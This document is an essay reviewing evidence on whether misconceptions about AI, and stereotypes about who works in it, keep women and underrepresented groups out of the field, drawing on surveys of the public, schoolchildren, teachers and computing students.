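# Misconceptions about AI, who enters the field, and the case for diverse perspectives in AI work

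## The claim, its parts and the evidence it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that builds systems for tasks such as using language, recognising images and making plans. Most people who research and build these systems are men. Many educators and researchers think this is partly because a false or narrow picture of AI turns some people away from the field. They think this leaves the field less diverse than it could be, which makes its research and products worse.

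### Where the argument came from

The argument predates the current interest in AI and grew out of worry about women's share of computing in the United States. Olson (2026), in *The engineering and tech gender gap has barely budged in 50 years*, uses official data to show that women earned 37% of US computer science bachelor's degrees in 1984 and that their share then fell for almost thirty years. By 2013 it was down to 18%, according to Fortune (2015).

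Near the 1984 peak, women in MIT's computer science and AI laboratories wrote *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983), a report on the many small ways well-meaning colleagues made the laboratories harder places for them to work. It dealt with how a department treats the women already in it. *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (Fisher and Margolis, 2002) also examined what students believe. In more than 230 interviews, computing students at Carnegie Mellon University repeatedly described the typical student as someone obsessed with computers to the exclusion of everything else. Many of the men said this description did not fit them either. Fisher and Margolis judged that it hurt women more, because women also faced constant doubts about their ability.

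In 2015, a Stanford summer programme for high-school girls applied the idea to AI. *Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program* (Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues, 2016) lists three barriers the programme was meant to address: a "limited perception of CS as a field", late exposure to technical ideas, and a lack of support from teachers and peers. In The Stanford Daily's *Artificial intelligence camp bridges STEM gender gap* (2016), Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded the programme, called it a hypothesis that a humanistic mission would attract a wider range of students. The programme grew into a national non-profit, AI4ALL. In Stanford HAI's *AI4ALL* (2020), Li said that if people want the technology to reflect who they are, its makers have to reflect them too.

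### Four steps, each of which can fail

The argument is that people's beliefs about AI raise or lower their interest in working on it, that this interest affects who enters the field and who stays, and that who is in the field affects what it researches and builds.

A belief can be common without affecting people's interest in a field. Ojha, Perdriau and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at a large public university in the United States for *Computing Specializations* (2023). Several worried about the harm AI can do, but none gave this as a reason to avoid it. Interest can also drop for reasons that have little to do with beliefs about the subject. Fisher and Margolis found that women who left computing because they were "just not interested" had often lost confidence first, usually after comparing themselves with classmates and rarely because of poor marks.

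Someone who is interested in AI may still not end up working in it. A pupil cannot take a course that her school does not offer, and AI4ALL's *Barriers to getting into AI* lists access first. Admissions, hiring, pay and treatment at work also matter after someone becomes interested.

A more diverse staff may build the same product as before if managers set the goals and newcomers have no say in them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) review research on diverse groups in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* and warn that adding people from marginalised backgrounds to a team without support from its leaders may set them up for failure.

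One step can also hold if another fails. Varied teams might build better AI even if false beliefs about it had no effect on who enters the field. Someone who doubts that variety improves the work can still want those beliefs corrected, because people who avoid computing by mistake miss out on well-paid jobs.

### Terms

A misconception about AI is a belief that conflicts with good evidence at the time someone holds it. The time matters because AI changes fast. At fourteen, a pupil may form a correct view of what AI systems cannot do. She may still hold that view at eighteen, when it has become false and she has to choose a degree.

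The definition excludes matters of value and contested beliefs, such as fear for one's career. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 28 students rated their stress about AI and their career prospects at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale, though 12 of those 23 chose 4, the midpoint. These students may be right to worry, so if worry drives some of them out of computing, a misconception will not have caused that loss to the field.

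A stereotype is a widely shared picture of what kind of person does a job and what the job is like. It can be accurate about many people in the job and wrong about the rest. In *Cultural stereotypes as gatekeepers*, Cheryan, Master and Meltzoff (2015) separate stereotypes about a field, such as "programmers work alone", from stereotypes about the people who might join it, such as "girls are bad at maths". A girl who is sure of her own ability may still be put off by the idea that programmers work alone. Stereotypes of a field are not always unflattering, and some people in computing take pride in them.

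Participation means studying AI, researching it, building it for a living or helping to govern it. It doesn't include using AI products, which a group can do heavily while taking little part in making them.

A group is underrepresented when its share of a field is well below its share of the population, or of the students from whom the field recruits. Whether a group counts as underrepresented can depend on which comparison is used. If a fifth of a laboratory's researchers are women, that share is far below women's share of the population but roughly matches their share of American computing graduates in the 2010s.

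Demographic diversity is variety in sex, race or ethnicity, nationality, class, age or disability. Cognitive diversity is variety in how people frame problems, what they know and which methods they try. Arguments for diversity in AI often conflate the two. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga hold that demographic diversity brings cognitive diversity only to the extent that people's backgrounds correlate with differences in knowledge and skill relevant to the task. They also describe a benefit that doesn't depend on such differences. People in visibly mixed groups expect their colleagues to know different things, so they spell out more and defer less to an assumed consensus.

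### What AI is, what the work is, and who does it

Beliefs about AI differ in how directly they bear on career decisions. Some concern what AI is. In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of about 195 pupils, 35 described AI as being like a person, and 12 thought it was a machine with preinstalled knowledge. Another 32 could not say what AI is or how it works, which is a lack of knowledge rather than a misconception.

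Other beliefs concern what AI work involves. The students Ojha and colleagues interviewed tended to think that all AI work requires mathematics and consists of training models, which means adjusting a program's internal numbers until it fits a set of data. Ojha and colleagues consider this too narrow because managers who hire for AI jobs report that training models is a fairly small part of the work. For the managers' view, they cite a manuscript that was still in preparation, so the correction has weaker support than the interview findings. The belief about mathematics is also partly right, since a good deal of AI research does require it.

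Finally, some beliefs concern who does the work. One student, asked what people say about those who do AI, answered, "That they're really smart."

Evidence that misconceptions about the nature of AI are common does little by itself to support the argument. A child who thinks a chatbot has feelings has no obvious reason to avoid a career in AI, and might even want one. Misconceptions about who succeeds in the field can affect that choice directly, because a student who thinks only exceptionally clever people succeed, and who does not feel exceptionally clever, has a reason to stay out.

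### Accurate beliefs can deter people too

Cheryan and colleagues stress that beliefs guide choices even when they are "completely disconnected from reality", but true beliefs guide choices too. Most people in AI are men, and a woman who knows this may expect to feel out of place. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argue that harassment, unfair pay and exclusionary hiring cause people to leave AI or avoid it, and that decades of attention to the supply of candidates have distracted companies from these conditions. They draw on a review of existing literature and do not measure how many people stay away for these reasons. But if they are right about the conditions, a woman who avoids the industry because of them is not mistaken. The remedy would be to change the workplace, and a campaign to improve its image would mislead her.

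Cheryan and colleagues consider a version of this objection when they ask whether it is fair to show girls a welcoming picture of computing if they will then enter a male-oriented culture. They answer that the usual picture is itself unrealistic, because it presents every computing workplace as the same narrow type, and that girls should also hear about the obstacles. This is a good defence of showing a wider range of real people and jobs, but not of making computing look better than it is.

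False beliefs can also attract people to the field. Some students interviewed by Ojha and colleagues saw AI as "cool" and prestigious. Some people might not enter the field if they had a more realistic idea of the daily work.

### When a belief changes who enters

A false belief can deter people from entering a field without changing the mix of people who enter. The mix can change if the belief is more common in one group or deters one group more. As an invented example, suppose 10% of people without the belief enter AI, and the belief halves that rate to 5%. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B hold the belief, then 7% of A (0.6 × 5% plus 0.4 × 10%) and 8% of B enter. If instead half of each group holds the belief but it deters only members of A, then 7.5% of A and 10% of B enter.

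| Who holds the belief (invented figures) | Whom it deters | Share of A entering | Share of B entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, 40% of B | Both groups | 7% | 8% |
| Half of each | Only A | 7.5% | 10% |
| Half of each | Both groups | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All of A, none of B | Both groups | 5% | 10% |

The share of a group that enters the field equals *b* × (1 − *h* × *r*), where *b* is the share who would enter without the belief, *h* is the share who hold it, and *r* is the fraction by which it cuts a holder's chance of entering. A belief therefore changes the make-up of the field only if it is more common in one group or affects one group more. If half of each group holds the belief and it deters both equally, correcting it would raise entry from 7.5% to 10% in both groups, so the field would grow by a third with the same make-up.

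CRA's *Sustained Fall in Share of Undergrad CS Degrees Granted to Women* (2006) records that the number of women earning computer science degrees in the United States rose by half between 1983 and 2002, while their share fell from 36% to 27%. Their share fell because the number of men earning these degrees grew faster.

If A and B are equally large, and everyone in A but nobody in B holds a belief that halves the chance of entering, A still supplies a third of the entrants. Women earned 18% of American computing degrees in 2013. For A's share to fall that low, the belief would have to cut the chance of entering by 78%, so a single belief that only halves the chance cannot account for a gap that wide.

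### Effect size

Few studies of beliefs follow people until they enter a field. Most measure something nearer to hand, such as interest on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scales vary. To compare results, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's *d*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ spread of individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, pooled across the two groups. If one group averages 4.5 for interest, the other averages 3.75 and the spread is 1.5, then *d* is 0.5.

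By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives a formula that converts *d* into the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. With no difference between the groups, the chance is 50%. For bell-shaped scores, it is about 56% at a *d* of 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8, so the groups overlap a great deal even when the effect is "large". *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the conventional cut-offs arbitrary and recommends comparison with other results in the same field. For social psychology, which includes much of the work on stereotypes, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites one set of benchmarks that puts small, medium and large at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65.

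A modest shift in average interest can matter a lot when only the most interested people enter a field. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve and that the top tenth go into AI. If a belief lowers its holders' interest by 0.36 of a standard deviation, the share of them above the same cutoff drops from 10% to 5%, the same halving as in the invented example. This holds only if the shift lasts until people choose a course or a job, and an experiment that measures interest after a few minutes doesn't show whether it does.

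### What each kind of study can show

A survey can show how common a belief is if the people who answer resemble the group being studied. It can also show that people who hold the belief are less interested in AI, but it cannot by itself show that the belief came first, since people with no interest in AI have little reason to learn what it is like.

Interviews can bring out beliefs that the writers of a questionnaire would not have thought to ask about, and they show how people reason from a belief to a choice. They don't show how common the belief is. Ojha and colleagues recruited through student clubs, deliberately chose more women than men, and had too few participants to compare the two groups. Their questions also let students mix their own views with views they had heard, so some answers may describe AI's reputation on campus rather than the speaker's own view.

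In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to different messages or settings, so a later difference between the groups that is too big to be chance must come from what they saw. Cheryan and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduate women read a made-up newspaper article. Those who read that computer scientists no longer fit the stereotype were more interested in majoring in computer science than those who read that they do fit it. This is good evidence that a belief can change interest, but it doesn't show whether any of the women went on to enrol.

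A before-and-after evaluation measures people, or an institution, before and after a programme. Without a comparison group, it cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes. At Carnegie Mellon, women went from 7 of 95 entrants in computer science in 1995 to 54 of 130 in 2000. Cheryan and colleagues present the rise as an example of the power of changing stereotypes, but note that the university also changed its recruiting. Fisher and Margolis are more guarded. They call the efforts to broaden students' picture of the field modest, and report that the university also stopped treating programming experience as essential for admission and began to look for character and leadership. That change alone could have raised the share of women admitted.

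Workforce and degree records cover far more people than any of these studies and show who is in the field, but not why. A low share of women could result from false beliefs, accurate beliefs about bad workplaces, a shortage of school courses or biased hiring. The records also don't show whether a different workforce would build different systems. Evidence on that has to come from studies of teams at work and tests of the AI systems themselves.

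## Surveys of what the public and students believe about AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many people misunderstand how AI systems work. They contain much less evidence on whether women and other underrepresented groups misunderstand it more often than others. Such a difference is one of the two ways false beliefs could change the make-up of the field.

### How Americans think a chatbot works

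In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The institute's report, *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI and an Appetite for Regulation*, is mostly about attitudes to AI, and its clearest finding is that a majority supports regulating it. A side result is that 45% believe ChatGPT and similar tools fetch each answer ready-made from a database, while 21% believe the replies come from a script that someone wrote beforehand. The full data are public, and in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the questions about how AI works.

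Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Fewer knew how a chatbot learns to write. The survey counted "it has read huge amounts of text" as the correct answer, and 39% chose it, while a third thought programmers had written rules for it. Asked what a chatbot does with a prompt, only 28% chose the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply.

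Regular users did no better on that last question. Some 27% chose the answer scored as correct and 44% chose the database, which matches the result for the whole public within the margin of error of about three points. Frequent users did better on how AI learns, as did graduates, and the youngest adults did best.

The four options about prompts drew 28%, 45%, 21% and 6%. These add up to 100%, so the figures show nobody as unsure. People guessing at random would have picked the answer marked correct a quarter of the time. Respondents can't all have been guessing, since so few believed in the hidden typist, but some of the 45% probably had no view until they read the options.

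Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but the analysis does not check whether people who chose the database trust chatbots more than those who didn't. It also uses a question about the word "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's inventions, to test whether people know that AI makes things up. About half (51%) knew the term, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Someone can know from experience that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that most of those who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons.

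### What students and children picture

Research on students is older and more scattered. *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of what learners think AI is, selected from 591 records. Eight of the studies covered schoolchildren, eight covered university students (mostly in medicine) and eight covered teachers. Half the studies had 81 participants or fewer. The literature search took place in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the review describes what people believed before most of them had used a chatbot.

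Bewersdorff and colleagues extracted 110 ideas from the 25 studies and sorted them into 42 categories under eight themes. Five studies found that learners treated AI systems as humanlike, and five found that they thought mainly of a few applications, such as robots and digital assistants. Four found that learners could not tell apart terms such as machine learning and neural network. These are counts of studies, so they don't show what share of students holds any of the ideas.

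As the review points out, not all 110 ideas are mistakes. One category is the belief that AI algorithms make mistakes, which is true. There are separate categories for the belief that AI works like the human brain and the belief that it is nothing like the human brain. The idea found in the most studies (six) was worry about job losses and harm to human life, which is a forecast that may turn out to be right. Some of the material concerns careers rather than how AI works, such as medical students' view that they will need to understand AI.

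In *What Do Children Think About AI?*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) surveyed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024. They asked the children whether they had heard of AI and whether they knew what it was, then asked them to define it, draw an example and pick out AI from eight pictures. Seven of the 180 schools they invited took part, so the sample may not be representative of Cypriot pupils in general.

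Among the pupils, 58% had heard of AI and 42% said they knew what it was. In their definitions, 50 pupils mentioned robots, 29 mentioned digital devices such as phones and televisions, and 22 mentioned applications such as TikTok or ChatGPT. Another 68 wrote that they did not know. Robots were also the most common subject of the drawings, appearing in 77 of them.

Kasinidou and colleagues call the link with robots a prevalent misconception, but they had asked for an example of AI, and a robot can be one. A child who drew a robot may have known that other things count too. The picture task is a better test because pupils could choose as many images as they liked. In that task, 199 pupils chose the robot, 172 the chatbot and 115 TikTok, whose feed does run on AI. Only 28 pupils, or 12%, chose only physical devices. Choosing the landline telephone, as 42 pupils did, was a clearer mistake.

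Older pupils were more likely to say they knew what AI is (56% of sixth graders against 36% of fourth graders). They also drew more robots (38% against 22%). Kasinidou and colleagues suggest that this reflects deeper understanding, which is hard to reconcile with counting robots as a misconception. The older children may have had more time to absorb the popular image of AI as a robot. Bewersdorff and colleagues suspect that films such as *The Terminator* spread this image. Among American adults, the association with robots has since weakened or was never as strong. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

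### Letting people explain in their own words

Open questions avoid suggesting an answer to respondents. Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, put open questions to 132 schoolteachers between September and November 2025. One question asked the teachers to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving its answer. The researchers dropped two people whose answers a chatbot had evidently written, then sorted the remaining replies with the help of a language model and checked a tenth of its work by hand.

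Most teachers (69%) gave an answer too vague to be wrong, such as that ChatGPT processes the instruction and produces a text. About 5% used technical terms, and the same share said that ChatGPT adapts to its user's habits. The other 28 teachers (21.5%) said that ChatGPT searches the internet or a database for information, which Aji and colleagues class as a misconception.

That is about half the share of Americans who chose the database when Searchlight offered it as an answer. The gap may have several causes, since this sample was of Indonesian teachers recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. One likely cause is the form of the question. Many people seem to have no theory of how a chatbot works, and a multiple-choice survey records them as holding a false one. This matters for the argument about careers because someone with no picture of AI may need an introduction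 to it more than a correction.

Researchers have tried to build better multiple-choice tests called concept inventories, in which each question has one correct answer and the wrong answers come from mistakes that real people make. *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* describes one for middle-school pupils, which its developers checked on 981 students. In *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*, Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) present what they call a first draft of one for adults without training in computing. They collected common mistakes from earlier studies, experts and new data of their own, then revised the questions with experts and lay people. The test is meant to compare populations and track changes over time, which the surveys above cannot do because each asks different questions.

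Even a good test may measure only part of what someone believes. In the short article *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Bahr (2026), one of the inventory's developers, draws on research in science teaching to argue that a person can hold contradictory beliefs in different contexts. A teacher might describe ChatGPT as a search engine on a questionnaire but still check its claims before using them in class.

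### Differences between groups

Men report more familiarity with AI than women do. In the Pew survey, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard or read a lot about it, and 22% of men and 15% of women were very or extremely confident in using a chatbot. These are self-reports, which may not match what people actually know. The Searchlight questions did test knowledge, but Mishra gives no separate figures for men and women.

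Among the Cypriot children, girls and boys were about equally likely to have heard of AI and to say they knew what it was, but some of their definitions differed. About 16% of boys and under 3% of girls described AI as something that answers questions, while 10% of girls and 4% of boys described it as skill with computers. The first difference is too large to attribute to chance. The second is barely statistically significant, and the study ran many such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

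Based on these results, Kasinidou and colleagues recommend teaching with examples from gaming and robotics for boys, and from education and social media for girls. The drawings they collected don't support this. Boys were twice as likely as girls to draw applications, mostly the logos of platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many drew robots. Lessons planned this way could teach children a stereotype they did not already hold.

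There is little evidence that women misunderstand AI more than men do. The adult surveys also don't show whether false beliefs deter women from working in AI more than they deter men, because none of them includes a question about wanting to work in the field.

The Pew figures below show that men and women differ clearly in what they expect from AI over the next 20 years, though nearly equal shares use chatbots.

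| US adults, February 2026 | Men | Women | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 55% | 41% | 61% | 36% |
| Ever use chatbots | 50% | 47% | 66% | 23% |
| Expect AI to be good for society | 22% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 36% | 43% | 48% | 35% |
| Expect AI to be good for them personally | 29% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Expect AI to be bad for them personally | 27% | 33% | 37% | 28% |

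*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found the same pattern in a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), men rated the models about 7 points higher than women of the same age, education, politics and level of use did. Enock and Margetts suggest that women are more cautious because harms that involve technology fall on them more often. Their survey didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the caution comes from experience, and teaching people how chatbots work shouldn't be expected to remove it.

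Pessimism about AI is also not a reliable sign of ignorance. Young American adults use chatbots most, have heard most about AI and did best on the Searchlight question about how it learns, but they are also the most likely to think it will harm society. Younger people in Britain were also slightly more negative. Graduates did better than non-graduates on the Searchlight questions about how AI learns and what a hallucination is, but education made no difference to attitudes in the British survey. In the Pew survey, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little, although those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect good.

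Awareness of AI also differs by class and ethnicity. White-collar workers did better than blue-collar and service workers on the Searchlight question about hallucinations. In the Pew survey, 60% of people with high incomes had heard a lot about AI, against 44% of those with low incomes. Asian Americans were the most likely ethnic group to have heard a lot, at 68%. White, Black and Hispanic adults were about equally likely to have done so, at 46% to 48%.

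Comparing countries is harder because the surveys differed in their samples and questions. The average British score was 56.7, which is slightly positive, while Americans in the Pew survey were more than twice as likely to expect AI to harm society as to benefit it. Enock and Margetts recruited their British sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and warn that its members are unusually comfortable online. About 68% of their sample used a chatbot at least weekly, against 35% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Regular users scored 19 points higher than other people, so if only 35% of the sample had been regular users, the average would have been about 6 points lower, or almost exactly neutral. Pew's question was also broader, because it covered AI in general and not just chatbots.

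The Indonesian teachers were far more favourable, with 96% supporting teachers' use of AI and 85% supporting students' use. They had vague or mistaken ideas of how ChatGPT works, but they were aware of the risks. When asked in what circumstances they would not support students' use of AI, many named cheating or dependence. Knowing how a system works, knowing how it can affect a classroom and approving of it are different things, so a survey that measures one is a poor guide to the others.

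### When the answer key goes out of date

Any figure for how many people are wrong about AI depends on which answers the survey counts as correct. AI systems changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and some of the answers counted as correct are now outdated.

Web search is the clearest example. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could not search the internet, so a teacher who told a class that it doesn't look anything up was right. OpenAI built web search into it in October 2024. With search on, a chatbot sends out a query, adds the pages it finds to the user's question and writes an answer from both. The Indonesian teachers were surveyed a year after this change, yet Aji and colleagues counted the reply that ChatGPT searches the internet as misinformed. They grouped it with the reply that ChatGPT consults a database, so an unknown share of the 21.5% in that category described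 a real feature of the product.

Searchlight's answer key is easier to defend, because a chatbot with search still composes its reply rather than fetching an exact answer from a database. But none of the four options described a chatbot that searches and then writes a reply. An American who had watched a chatbot list the websites it was reading might well have picked the database option as the closest match. Many people also encounter AI mainly through search. In the Pew survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

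The keyed answer, that a chatbot guesses the next word, is also incomplete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as one of the misconceptions. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a vast body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which changes what it tends to write. Finally, they connect it to tools such as search engines and databases, and feed the results back into the model for its next step. The model still produces its output one token at a time, so the keyed answer is true, but it leaves out the later training and the tools.

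People go wrong when they conclude from this that the system can only string likely words together. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Another system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to propose solutions and a separate program to score them. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several, which it could not have done by repeating what was most common in the training data.

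In September 2026, Bahr was still telling teachers that the leading models are "just stochastic parrots with good marketing". The phrase comes from a 2021 critique of language models. Lin points out that the claim that models stitch words together without meaning was only one part of that critique, which also dealt with their scale, the sources of their data and the harms of humanlike text. The claim about meaning began as an argument among researchers, but five years later a lesson on misconceptions teaches it as the right answer.

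Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date fastest. To correct the idea that AI is nothing like the brain, Bewersdorff and colleagues explain that AI has its own strengths but may be unable to do things that people find easy, such as understanding context and recognising emotions. That was a reasonable caution in 2023. A pupil who repeats it about a chatbot in 2026 underrates a system that follows long conversations and can usually tell when a message is angry or sad. Bahr writes that a model trained to recognise cats cannot suddenly identify dogs, and extends the point to today's leading models. This is true of an image classifier trained only on cats, but a current chatbot that accepts pictures can identify dogs and most other animals without further training, because its makers trained it on a far wider range of material.

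Bahr also lists the belief that general AI already exists as a misunderstanding, arguing that every current system is specialised for one task, such as generating text. But generating text now includes writing programs, translating and working through a diagnosis. Lin reports a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Lin, like Bahr, rejects the claim that current models are general intelligences, but whether such a system counts as general depends on the definition. Because the belief is contested, a test that marks either answer wrong measures whether respondents agree with the test's writers.

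Other corrections still hold. AI decisions are not inherently objective, because the data and the designers' choices can introduce bias. Programmers also cannot explain exactly how a neural network reached a particular decision. Both corrections concern how developers make these systems, which has changed less than what the systems can do.

This makes it hard for a test to track understanding over the years. Suppose that in 2023 a woman correctly answers that a chatbot does not search the web. In 2025 she changes her answer because she has learned that it now does. With the original answer key, her score falls even though she has learned something. Updating the key would fix that, but the two scores would no longer measure the same thing. Lin recommends that any claim about what a model can do should specify the whole system, including its tools. Survey writers could do the same by asking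 about a named product at a given date and stating whether search is on. They could also let people answer that they don't know.

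## Interviews and surveys on why students choose or avoid AI

Several studies asked university students whether they wanted to work in AI, or about something close to it, such as taking an AI course or planning to stay in the field. The surveys of the general public did not include this question. Nearly all of the students were already studying computing or engineering, so their answers can help explain why a computing student specialises in something other than AI, but not why a school-leaver never considers computing.

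### What computing students said

Ojha and colleagues quote their 17 interviews at length, so readers can check the conclusions against what students said. Many students connected AI with maths. One, whom the paper calls Quincy, said that "all of AI/ML is essentially just math" (ML is machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Another, Mahir, said the university's AI course was probably one of its most challenging and thought the amount of maths had given it that reputation. Kasey had considered taking the course but held back, saying, "I'm just afraid that it will be too difficult."

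Kasey is the only student quoted as avoiding AI because of a belief about it. Ojha and colleagues infer that some students avoid AI courses because they see the subject as mathematical and therefore too hard. That may well be right, but Kasey did not mention maths, and the students who linked maths with difficulty had not avoided AI.

The interviews also covered cybersecurity, and students gave reasons for avoiding it more readily than they did for AI. Idris was less interested because much of the work involves programming close to the hardware. Diane found the course's reputation so intimidating that she never wanted to explore it. In Ojha and colleagues' slides on the study, Gail says one reason she did not want to go into security was that she had heard it is very male-dominated. Students could therefore give such reasons in these interviews when they had them, but they gave few about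 AI. This is weak evidence that beliefs put fewer of these students off AI than off cybersecurity. AI was also the more popular of the two subjects among them.

Ojha and colleagues conclude that students think "innately smart" people work in AI, but the quotations support a weaker claim. Students described people in AI as really smart or strong-minded. Nobody quoted on AI said that this ability is inborn or cannot be taught, as a brilliance belief holds. Asked who gets encouraged to pursue AI, Idris described people who already have the resources and have "been coding for ages", which are acquired advantages. The difference matters for teaching, because a student who thinks AI needs inborn talent may need evidence that people can learn it, while a student who thinks it favours those who started early may need a beginners' course. Ojha and colleagues also apply the stereotype of a masculine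 culture to both AI and cybersecurity, but the quoted remarks about men concern cybersecurity or computing in general.

Beliefs about AI drew some students to the field. Idris chose AI courses because the problems they wanted to work on "can be solved with AI", and Parth thought employers valued AI skills because almost any business could use them.

The researchers revised their questions three times during the study and added the ones about stereotypes only after the first interviews, so a count of how many of the 17 students mentioned a stereotype would mean little. The interviews also provide almost no evidence about why Black or Hispanic students might avoid AI, because twelve of the students were Asian or Asian American, two were white and three did not give their ethnicity.

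Cowit and Fiesler (2024) surveyed a different set of students at a large public research university, asking similar questions, and the results largely confirmed the interview findings. The sample was 72.5% white, 7.5% Hispanic and 5% Black. These percentages fit a sample of about 80, which would include six Hispanic and four Black students, again too few to compare.

The survey found no significant effect of gender, but its sample was small. With about 53 men and 24 women, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, well above a medium effect. Even if women were moderately more likely than men to see AI as a field for the exceptionally clever, this survey would probably not detect it.

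### Who takes an AI course

Barretto, LaChance and colleagues came closer to measuring students' actual choices when they surveyed 159 undergraduates for *Exploring Why Underrepresented Students Are Less Likely to Study Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups were about six times less likely than other students to take a standard AI course. Women and men did not differ significantly.

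The sixfold figure is rough. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of the 159 students came from underrepresented groups and that half of the others took the course. A sixfold gap would then mean that only three or four of the 40 did, and two more would have reduced the gap to less than fourfold. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The result for women is also easy to overinterpret, because a gender gap can arise earlier, when people choose a degree, with no further gap among those who chose computing.

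According to Ojha and colleagues' summary of the study, many of the students attributed their choice to a lack of interest in the field, especially its technical content. This answer comes directly from the students the argument is about, but it is hard to interpret. Lack of interest can be a plain preference, or it can follow a loss of confidence, as Fisher and Margolis found among women who left computing at Carnegie Mellon. A questionnaire that records "not interested" does not distinguish between the two.

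The answer also doesn't show that students were mistaken, since a standard AI course usually is technical. If these students knew what the course contained and did not want it, correcting their picture of AI would not have changed their minds. A course that taught the same methods through problems they cared about might have. Ojha and colleagues cite the study in their slides as evidence that underrepresented students were put off by their "perception" of the content, which leaves open whether that perception was wrong.

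Ojha and colleagues found that many of the students they spoke to had a definite picture of AI before taking any course in it. They contrast their results with earlier interviews by Michael Hewner, a computing education researcher, who found that students had few firm goals and followed the curriculum until they met a course they particularly liked or disliked. Ojha and colleagues conclude that AI classes alone cannot correct students' picture of AI, because not all students will enrol in them, and suggest also using introductory programming courses and student clubs.

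Most of this evidence comes from studies of a single university, where one course or lecturer can shape what all the students think of the subject. *Generating Diverse Talent*, a study presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, avoids that problem by using a survey that followed computing students at 16 American research universities. It found statistically significant differences in interest in AI by both gender and race, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a large survey, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The abstract does not specify how large the differences were or which groups were more interested.

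The gender result and the one from 2021 can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Barretto and colleagues asked about a course, while the newer study was about interest, and a survey across 16 universities can detect differences that a survey of 159 people would miss. Neither result identifies a cause. The newer study ends with a call for research into what makes students interested in AI, which is the step that a false belief would have to affect.

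### Confidence and the decision to stay

In *Gendered Professional Role Confidence and Persistence*, Ren and Olechowski (2020) of the University of Toronto studied which students who had already chosen AI meant to stay in it. They measured expertise confidence, a student's sense of having learned what the job requires, and career-fit confidence, the sense of being suited to the career. They used ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that people report on an ordered scale, such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely". It estimates how much the odds of a higher answer change with each factor when the other measured factors stay the same.

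Both kinds of confidence were associated with a stronger intention to pursue an AI career. U of T Engineering, the university's engineering faculty, reports that this was true of both women and men among the 279 students surveyed. Confidence could therefore help explain the shortage of women only if women have less of it, or if a lack of it affects them more. Ojha and colleagues cite earlier research that found women were less confident than men in mathematics, which reduced their interest in pursuing it. If students see AI as mostly maths, that difference in confidence could extend to AI.

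The survey doesn't establish that students become confident before they decide on a career in AI. Those who have already decided have reason to take extra courses and look for internships, which would make them more confident. Low confidence is also not always a misconception, since a student who doubts her preparation may be right. A researcher would have to compare her confidence with her marks to tell.

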